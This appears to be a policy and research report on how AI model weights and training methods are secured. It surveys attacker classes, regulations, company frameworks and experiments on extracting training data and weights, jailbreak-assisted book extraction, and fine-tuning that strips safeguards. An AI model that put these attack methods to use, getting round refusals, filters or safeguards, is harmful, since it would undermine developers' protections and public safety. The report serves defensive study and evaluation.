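A thief may not need the weights if the company's methods are easier to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It cites research finding that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers, but can use the method for several generations of models.

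Twenty experts contributed, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated the feasibility of attacks and the strength of defences, and the researchers looked for gaps between the two. The researchers produced a list of 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. Most of the new attacks involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or coaxing information out of a former employee. The experts thought that even an OC1 amateur could manage several of the 44, because those attacks depend on the target's carelessness rather than the attacker's skill.

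The main defence is to limit how much each person knows. At ISL2, researchers share sensitive work only with teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people, and ISL4 separates them with encryption. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the insights remotely. These restrictions are a heavy burden for researchers, whose ideas often come from combining different fields. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought they were essential for defending against states.

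Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the protection a company would probably need for a given insight against a given attacker, and the company chooses which insights and attackers to consider. A company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods. They kept the 2024 OC definitions word for word, including the budgets, although AI had since made many kinds of hacking cheaper.

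### Which attacker the rules name

The EU comes closest to making developers state in writing which attackers they will defend against. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A company that signs must define a "Security Goal" for models that pose systemic risks, specifying the attackers its defences should stop, "including non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

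This wording sets a minimum, since a company that signs the Code cannot ignore criminals or employees as possible attackers. But it does not specify how capable the criminals are, and a company can say that it does not expect an attack by a foreign state. The company must also report to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet the goal and how far they follow relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 report as an example of such guidance. The AI Office can therefore ask why a company planned for one of RAND's attacker classes and not the next.

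The Code is more specific about some of the defences. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies must run background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and train staff to recognise insider threats. They must also isolate models to reduce the risk of them copying themselves out, and commission regular independent security reviews. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective.

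The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but it also means one company's open release can end another company's security duties. "Less capable" also needs careful interpretation, since a model may be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous task.

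California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, but it doesn't specify how capable those attackers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer that promises to protect against a strong attacker therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" security.

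The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 referred to sophisticated attackers, which at least rules out assuming that only amateurs will try. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Neither state's law specifies the attacker's budget. The next American rules that could do so are the minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 under the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies.

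### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to name its attacker fairly clearly. Its earlier policy was to check whether a sufficiently dangerous model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. The attackers in scope, roughly OC3, included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that hack widely without singling out a target. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protection in place before a model reached the next capability level.

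Version 3.0 of the policy, released in 2026, changed this. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the recommendations in version 3 include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's existing safeguards still apply. The policy therefore names a stronger attacker than before, but mostly in its advice to the industry.

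Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive, because SL4 is expensive and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind less careful competitors. The argument is weaker for theft than for other risks, because a competitor's poor security does not make the theft of a company's own weights less harmful unless the competitor's model is just as capable.

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% on how clearly it described the security it would need. G42 aims in its framework to make theft of the weights "highly unlikely" by individuals and organisations, explicitly including state-sponsored ones. Google DeepMind scored 75% because it ties RAND's security levels to particular capabilities and gives reasons,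 although it recommends stronger security without firmly promising it. OpenAI scored lowest, at 10%, because it declined to state what level of security would be enough.

The companies scored much lower on quantitative containment thresholds, which are measurable targets for keeping a model from being stolen or escaping. Ten of the twelve scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 50%, again for referring to RAND's levels. That score seems generous. RAND puts figures on the attacker's people, time and money, but a company that adopts SL3 does not commit to any measured result, such as the share of simulated thefts its defences must stop.

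The grades cover written promises and involve some subjective judgement, so a company with a vague framework may still have good security. But outsiders need a written promise to tell whether the company has kept it. The frameworks also let the companies lower their targets. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, and Anthropic's allowed it to reduce its required safeguards if a rival released equally dangerous capabilities without them.

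Few companies had promised to watch whether attackers were getting stronger. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of getting a model to do dangerous work. Meta scored slightly higher because it acknowledged that lack of money may become less of an obstacle to misuse over time.

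## Experiments on extraction, and what a failed attack proves

RAND's experts gave an amateur at most a 20% chance of getting closer to a model's weights by sending it queries, but RAND did not test this by running attacks. Other researchers have paid to query commercial models and published the results. Most of their attacks cost far less than the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur. The failed attacks are harder to interpret than the successful ones, and they matter more for data protection law, because a developer who wants to show that a model is anonymous will usually have to point to attacks that did not work.

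### Training data from ChatGPT

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tested how much training data an attacker can extract without already having any of it. They first prompted nine open models, whose training data is public, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. They collected a billion tokens of output from each model and searched its training data for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and several million different memorised passages.

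An earlier attack of the same kind, on the older model GPT-2, had yielded only about 600 confirmed passages of training data. Nasr and colleagues concluded that this attack had worked much better than anyone realised. The earlier researchers had to check the output by hand with internet searches, so they missed most of the training data in it.

When tested with the same method, gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, appeared 50 times more private than any earlier model. The team suspected that its chat training was hiding what it had memorised. They found a prompt that made it drop its chatbot style and produce training data 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with $200 of queries, and estimated that further queries would yield over ten times as many. An assessor who used only the first method would have rated this model the safest of all.

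The new attack failed on the other commercial models the researchers tried. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2025 version of the research adds a second attack, which uses fine-tuning and also works through publicly available interfaces.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues ran their book experiments in August and September 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, so they probably missed some memorised text. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. They could not get any of the models to continue it correctly.

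Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book for $2.44, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% for $8.16, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak and then produced 95.8% for about $120. GPT-4.1, also jailbroken, produced 4.0%. These costs exclude the jailbreaking, which was cheap. The settings differed for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the four companies. All four have since released newer models.

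GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but this does not show that it had memorised only that chapter. It sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier, and starting from later chapters could also extract other memorised text. The providers had 90 days' notice before publication, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

The choice of test can change the result even for the same model and book. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports two measurements of how much Meta's Llama 2 70B had memorised of *The Great Gatsby*. A simple test, which takes the model's most likely next token at every step, gave 7.24%. A stronger test, which uses the probability the model assigns to the book's actual words, gave 20.91%. A developer who reported only the simple test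 would understate the leakage by almost two-thirds.

Tests can also overstate extraction. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that models sometimes reproduce text that was not in their training data, and that an attacker can get some of it with little effort. A short match may therefore be a coincidence or a common phrase, which is why researchers require long matches. The same paper found that extraction takes less effort the more the attacker already knows, so a test has to specify that prior knowledge.

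### Why parameter extraction stops at one layer

The $20 attack by Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They estimated that extracting the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. The method depends on a feature of the final layer that the rest of the model lacks.

Let *h* be the list of *d* internal numbers that reaches the final layer, and let *W* be that layer's table of weights, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model's scores are *z = Wh*. An attacker who collects many lists of scores can arrange them as the columns of a table, *Z = WH*, where each column of *H* is the corresponding *h*. Each column of *Z* has one score per token, which is far more than *d* scores, but the columns can vary in only *d* independent ways. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, counts those ways and so reveals *d*.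 The team found that *d* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage.

*Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the same calculation yields a transformed version of *W*. The attacker cannot undo the transformation from the scores alone, because *(WA)(A⁻¹H)* equals *WH* for any invertible *d × d* matrix *A*, so *WA* fits the scores exactly as well as *W* does.

This shortcut does not work on the earlier layers because they include nonlinear steps and a customer cannot see each layer's inputs or outputs. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) describes attempts to recover the weights of neural networks layer by layer. Several stages needed internal information that a query service does not provide, including the correct weights of the preceding layers, so the paper calls its results "assisted extraction". It also warns that a copy can give the same answers as the original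 and still have different weights, so a successful imitation does not prove that anyone has recovered the weights.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. *From Models to Services*, a review from November 2026, still cites the $20 and $2,000 figures for commercial models. RAND's low scores for this attack have therefore been fairly accurate as a forecast of whole-model recovery. But RAND counted any step closer to the weights as a success, and by that definition a team of specialists succeeded with 2% of an amateur's budget. Repeating the attack now takes less skill because the method is public.

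Providers can also block this attack by withholding the numerical scores it relies on. The services that Ahmed and colleagues used, for example, returned only text. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a less drastic defence, which alters the scores slightly so that they no longer reveal *d*. Training-data extraction is harder to prevent because it uses the answers themselves, which a provider can filter but cannot withhold from paying customers.

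| Experiment | Target | What it yielded | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | More than 10,000 passages of training data | $200 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | ada and babbage | The final layer, up to a transformation | Under $20 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo | The final layer (not carried out) | Under $2,000 (estimate) |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% of a novel | $2.44 |
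| Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | Grok 3 | 70.3% of the same novel | $8.16 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% of the same novel | $119.97 |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% of the same novel | $1.37 |

These figures don't show whether extraction is getting cheaper, because the attacks extracted different things (web passages, a layer of weights and a novel) and each provider sets its own prices. Showing a trend would require repeating one attack on comparable models over several years, which none of these teams did. The table does show that money was not the obstacle. A regulator who relied on cost alone would have to treat all of these attacks as means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

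### The intruder test of Google search data

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Alphabet, Google's parent company, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must anonymise the data. Alphabet has to remove user identifiers and the time of day, and drop any query containing a name or other term that 50 or fewer signed-in users searched for in the previous 13 months. It must also split each user's history into fragments of at most three related queries. Recipients have to keep the data in a separate, audited system and may not try to identify anyone.

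d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, tested the data with an attacker taken from legal guidance. They started with the ICO's motivated intruder and imagined this person as an analyst at a rival search engine. Six people, who between them knew English, Estonian, French, Spanish, Turkish and German, played the part from 19 October to 9 November 2026. They knew how the anonymisation worked and could write code. They used Google's Gemini inside a locked environment that Alphabet provided, and Claude or ChatGPT outside it to collect public information.

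In some ways this intruder was weaker than a real rival. The team did not break the law, contact anyone, open accounts or pay for information, and their ethics approval ruled out looking for friends and relatives. They also had no search logs of their own to compare with Google's. But they did not face the audits and penalties that a real recipient would.

The main attack began with real people, many of them conference speakers. Someone who travels to a conference may still search for things back home, such as their employer's login page, which makes their searches stand out from those of local people. AI models compiled profiles from public sources and compared the profiles with searches from the matching region, language and week.

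The team targeted 98,501 people and proposed matches for 1,972 of them. Alphabet checked these against its account records and found that 93 were right, 1,118 were wrong and 761 were unclear. The correct matches covered 0.094% of the targets. The team also started from distinctive searches and looked for the person behind them, but found only two possible matches. Alphabet checked matches in batches of at least ten, so nobody knows whether those two were correct.

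The whole test took 283 hours, or about three hours for each correct match. At the average EU labour cost, that is roughly €105 per person identified, not counting the use of Gemini or Alphabet's checking. Each match took more than five hours at first, and the time fell as the team automated more of the work. Researchers did measure this effort repeatedly on much the same task, although the team was also gaining experience and changing its targets. When the team sent the AI's proposed matches to Alphabet without human review, it identified a larger share of its targets (0.122%, against 0.045% with review), but a smaller share of the proposed matches was correct.

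The legal result depends on which number one uses. d'Entremont and colleagues accept that €105 would not deter a motivated attacker. They still consider the risk insignificant, because the rate of 0.094% is below the 0.47% threshold they set in advance. They derived the threshold from the strictest published standards, assuming that five such teams would attack and that the recipients' security controls would prevent some attempts. The EDPB's guidelines contain no such figure. If all the unclear matches were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, well above the threshold. An average also reveals little about the people who are easiest to identify, whereas the EDPB wants the likelihood to be insignificant for everyone.

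The best argument for the team's conclusion is that a real intruder could not have asked Alphabet which matches were right. About one match in twenty was correct, so the intruder would mostly have named the wrong people. This resembles the EDPB's salary example.

Alphabet paid for the study and checked the matches, but it did not design the attacks. A high identification rate would probably have helped it more than a low one, because it has to hand this data to its competitors and its own testers had reported identifying several people in less than two hours under an earlier draft of the measures.

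### When an attack finds nothing

A failed attack is evidence only about the kind of attacker the testers had in mind. Anthropic has a system, originally called Clio, that summarises how people use Claude and is supposed to keep individual conversations private. Outside auditors tested it for a 2026 pilot programme and could not re-identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed a stronger attacker, who could add conversations to the collection being summarised and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. They ran a local copy of the system on invented medical conversations. The attacker was almost never wrong and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations, although the proportion fell in larger collections.

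Both results can be correct, because the auditors had not considered an attacker with this combination of abilities and aims. Anthropic questioned how feasible such an attack would be in practice but acknowledged the general risk. Annamalai and colleagues recommend that auditors assume more capable attackers than the ones they think most likely.

Even a test that simulates the right attacker may be unable to detect a leak. Brännvall and colleagues, of the Swedish research institute RISE, show this with membership inference, in which a tester guesses whether a model was trained on a given record. Suppose the test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and the tester applies it to 1,000 training records. A model that leaks nothing will still produce one flag on average. It will produce three or more flags 8.0% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm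 below 5%, the tester therefore needs at least four flags before concluding that the model leaks.

Now suppose that one person's record does leak and that the attack always flags it. The tester will see four flags only if the attack also wrongly flags at least three other records, which happens about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of tests, the result looks like chance and the leak goes unnoticed. The chance of detection rises to 26% with two leaking records, 63% with three, and 100% with four.

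The smallest leak that the test will find with at least 95% probability, its detection limit, is four records in this example. The limit rises to 12 if the attack catches only half of the leaking records, and to 67 if it catches a tenth. Testing more records does not solve the problem. With 100,000 records and the same error rate, the test can detect a leak affecting 0.036% of them, but that is still about 36 people.

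A membership test on a thousand records that finds "no leakage" cannot rule out that the model exposes one person, and exposing one person would be enough to defeat a claim of anonymity. A developer who reports the result without the test's detection limit claims more than the test can support.

### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence that a model does not reveal its training data. One is formal evidence, a mathematical guarantee that usually comes from adding noise through differential privacy. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can affect the result. In the basic version, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a person was in the data by at most *e*^ε. If ε is 1, this can raise the attacker's belief from 1% to at most 2.67%, or from 50% to at most about 73%.

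This guarantee holds against every attacker, including those using methods not yet invented. But stronger protection requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate, so developers of large models commonly choose a large ε. The US standards agency NIST notes that many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and that the higher ones may not protect people meaningfully. At ε = 20 the odds could rise by a factor of about 485 million. The guarantee may also cover only a single record, which protects someone less if they appear in many. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said what value of ε is small enough.

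Testers get empirical evidence of leakage by attacking the model. A successful attack shows that the model leaks and puts a lower limit on how much, provided the success was not due to chance or a biased test. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. Unlike a guarantee, it does not put an upper limit on the leakage.

Indirect evidence includes documentation of how the developer trained the model and simple measures of its performance. A hospital might say that its model has only a handful of coefficients, learned from several thousand patients, and performs almost as well on new patients as on those it was trained on. This is easy to establish and reassuring for a model of that kind. A model that does much better on its training data than on new data must be leaking something, but the absence of that gap doesn't prove the model is safe, because it may still have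 memorised a few unusual people.

### How to validate an attack test

A laboratory that tests meat for drug residues must show that its method can find them. Under EU rules, a screening method may wrongly pass no more than 5% of samples that break the limit. Brännvall and colleagues want re-identification tests to be validated in the same way. Before relying on a test, its users should try it on cases with known leakage to establish its detection limit, whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate, and how uncertain its results are.

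Anonymeter is a tool for testing synthetic data. Its developers tested its attacks by copying a known fraction of the original records into a release and checking that the measured risk rose with the fraction copied. It usually did, but one of the tool's three attacks failed this check on two datasets. The developers could not have learned this from attacking real releases alone.

Testers can plant "canaries", which are made-up records, in a model's training data. If an attack does not find the canaries, its failure to find real people is only weak evidence that their records can't be extracted. Even if it finds the canaries, the tester still has to assume that the most exposed real records behave like them.

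Testers also need similar records that were not used in training, which they should set aside at random before training starts. Records collected afterwards can differ from the training records in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Brännvall and colleagues cite a study of eight published collections in which a method that did not use the model at all did better than the attacks being evaluated. They also want testers to choose the attacks and pass marks in advance, to be independent of whoever decides on the release, and to report results for the most exposed records. In one case they cite, an attack identified 4% of records overall but identified the most exposed one 99.9% of the time.

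A validation covers one kind of model, one assumed attacker and the attacks known at the time, so it is not a permanent certificate. There is not yet a shared set of reference cases or an official body that approves such tests.

The search-data test met some of these conditions, since the team set its threshold in advance and Alphabet checked every match submitted. But those checks could not show how many identifiable people the team missed. Adding searches by consenting volunteers to the data would have helped estimate that number. A developer who hires a team to try to steal its weights could similarly leave a known weakness in a copy of its systems. If the team misses that weakness, its failure to reach the weights is little evidence that they are secure.

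## Experiments on removing safeguards by fine-tuning

Someone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusals with a little more training, because teaching a model to refuse mostly changes how it responds and usually leaves its underlying abilities in place. The model learns nearly all of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous amount of text, and the developer teaches it to refuse in a later, much shorter stage. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a "wrapper" over abilities a model already has.

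An attacker needs to do only a tiny fraction of the training that the developer did. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used 305 million, or about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. It took around 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip rents for $4 an hour, the attack costs about $136, well under RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur attacker. Attackers can reduce the cost further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

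That attack tried to add knowledge the model had never learned. Most attacks on safeguards try to unlock an ability the model already has but its refusals block, which takes much less training. An attacker may therefore get past a model's refusals easily and still struggle to teach it something new.

### A benchmark of 21 open models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on 21 open models with up to about 8 billion weights, including five versions with added defences. It assumes an attacker who has all the weights and can change them in any way. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, two of which used only harmless training data, and used software to search 40 combinations of settings for each kind. They did not set a budget in dollars.

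An attack succeeded if the model gave more useful answers to harmful requests and lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The second condition matters because careless fine-tuning can severely damage a model's abilities. Without this condition, the most harmful version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B would agree to help with almost anything but do so badly, and its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

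Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack on it. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after training on 64 examples. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own use can damage the safeguards by accident.

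These scores show that refusals are easy to remove, but not that the model's answers would work. A small model with no refusals may still contain too little information to help a criminal much.

The added defences made little difference. The best of the five lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence had already dropped from about 45% to 18% on the general test before any attack. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves. With four of these, the average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models they tried.

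They also adjusted two defences to resist a weak attacker, who could take only 64 training steps (small updates to the weights) with data that was 98% harmless. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82. If a developer published only the first result, the report would be accurate, but it would cover only an attacker who stops after 64 steps without any reason to.

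The researchers have released their toolkit, which runs the chosen attacks from a single script. Defenders need it to check their work, but novices can also use it to carry out the attacks.

### Why lasting safeguards have failed

Researchers have been using fine-tuning to remove refusals since 2023. That year, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning undermines a model's safety training even when the user does not intend it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, in research that became known as BadLlama.

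Other researchers then tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. One method, RepNoise, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text so that an attacker has less to recover. Another, TAR (short for tamper-resistant safeguards), trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In 2024, Qi and colleagues retested both and found that changing the training data, the prompt format or even the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, could overturn the original conclusions. Hossain and colleagues cite a later review, which found that designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best last for several hundred.

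The 2024 tests varied the details of the attack. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights and fine-tuned each for three passes through 9,000 public examples of harmful answers. They repeated this at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights.

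In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so most of the defences made almost no difference by then.

The figure of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look slightly worse than they were, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. A defence called VAA kept one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout, but it cut Zephyr's score on a short general test from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but also much less capable. Zloczower and colleagues used one dataset and one type of attack, and they accept that even longer training might have defeated VAA too.

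They traced the failures to the way researchers design these defences. In simplified form, one common type trains the model to minimise

max L(θ + δ), over all δ in Δ

Here θ stands for the released weights and δ for the change an attacker makes to them. L measures how badly the changed model behaves, and Δ is the set of changes the designer considers. Training reduces the worst value of L within Δ but gives no guarantee for changes outside it. Δ is in effect a mathematical reasonable-attacker standard. An attacker who trains for longer moves the weights beyond Δ, and nothing in the published file prevents this. Other defences simulate a short attack during training and have the same weakness if the real attack is longer.

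Some designers state openly which attackers their safeguards don't cover. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes releasing most of a model's weights normally while freezing or encrypting a small part that is critical for safety. It assumes an attacker who changes only the exposed weights. It excludes attackers who would bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that this costs substantially more than ordinary fine-tuning and that an attacker with much greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead. But replacing a small part of a model may cost far less than training a new one, so many attackers might be able to afford the replacement but not the training.

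In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. They point out that a single professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download and run. The framework comes from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which releases open models itself and so has little reason to exaggerate this danger. A standard should therefore assume a skilled attacker, since the typical user's skill hardly matters if skilled people share their work.

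### Filtering the training data

Since refusals only hide what a model knows, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material. They removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch. Software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set, while a milder version had a small AI model review some of them first. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated subjects as those trained on unfiltered data.

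The researchers measured success with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% on the standard test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

The attacker trained the models on 24,453 specialist documents for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack, which was more than ten times larger than those earlier defences had withstood. They also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, whereas circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working.

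Attacks worked much better when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, because the model could use the information. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right documents may not need the model. This is a fair point when the attacker needs a single fact, but a weaker one when the model can read hundreds of papers and work out how they fit together.

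They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. Creating the specialist collection and its test questions cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good data. If so, RAND's amateur could afford the computing for this attack but not the data.

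How much protection filtering gives depends on the subject. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which covers specialised biology models, assumes an attacker who avoids most of that expense by fine-tuning on public datasets. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text do not consistently resist fine-tuning any better, probably because abusive language doesn't require rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models that were weaker than others of their size, so their results may not apply to the most capable models.

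### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI was the strongest attacker in any of these studies. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company fine-tuned the larger version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an adversary that could not train a comparable model from scratch but has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. That budget exceeds RAND's OC3, the class for criminal syndicates, and falls within OC4.

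OpenAI first reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without hurting its general performance. It then tried to make the model more capable by training it on specialist tasks with a web browser or a computer terminal.

Biology scores rose substantially, but some of the increase came only from the model no longer refusing to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the rest. The two models performed about equally on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

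Fine-tuning barely improved the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It usually failed for general reasons, such as wasting time or giving up too early. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this fine-tuning did not bring the model to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it set both the threshold and the test. But few outsiders could have mounted a better attack at the time, and the study lists what the team left out. The team did not put the filtered biology documents back, and it used fairly simple software to direct the model's work.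 It also did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes the comparison with them less informative.

A result from gpt-oss seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar closed model trained without that cut. Most likely, a model can learn most of what is in a large collection from half of it. Developers who say they "filtered" the data should therefore state how much was left.

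### Stated budgets and next year's attacker

An amateur with a rented machine and public data can remove the refusals from the open models in these studies, so a developer cannot count on refusals for protection once the weights have been stolen or openly released. The attacker's budget matters more for adding an ability the model lacks than for restoring one that refusals block. Careful filtering may leave an amateur unable to obtain the data needed to add an ability, and in 2025 even a budget in the millions did not make gpt-oss clearly more capable than o3.

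As with failed extraction attacks, these results hold only for the models and methods tested, and the obstacles are shrinking. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that the skill needed for fine-tuning is a fragile barrier because AI agents can increasingly do the engineering. That would leave cost as the main protection. The cost of data may also fall. OpenAI used o3 to write some of its training exercises, and later models should be able to write better ones.

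Next year's attacker may also start from a better model. In July 2026, the British and US government testers UK AISI and CAISI assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. A year earlier, no version of gpt-oss had completed even one of OpenAI's exercises unaided, although OpenAI used a different simulation, so the two results are not directly comparable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, so the testers did not need to remove them first.

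## Break-ins and copying campaigns: tests with AI agents, incidents and security reviews

Most of the attackers in the fine-tuning studies start with the weights file, which they would have to steal if the model were closed. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The main incidents of 2026 do not include a confirmed theft either, but in some of them outsiders gained more access to AI companies' systems than they should have had.

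In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key for its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic does not offer to the general public. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could query the model but did not obtain its weights or customers' data. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which covers what is probably the same incident, reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day its limited release began.

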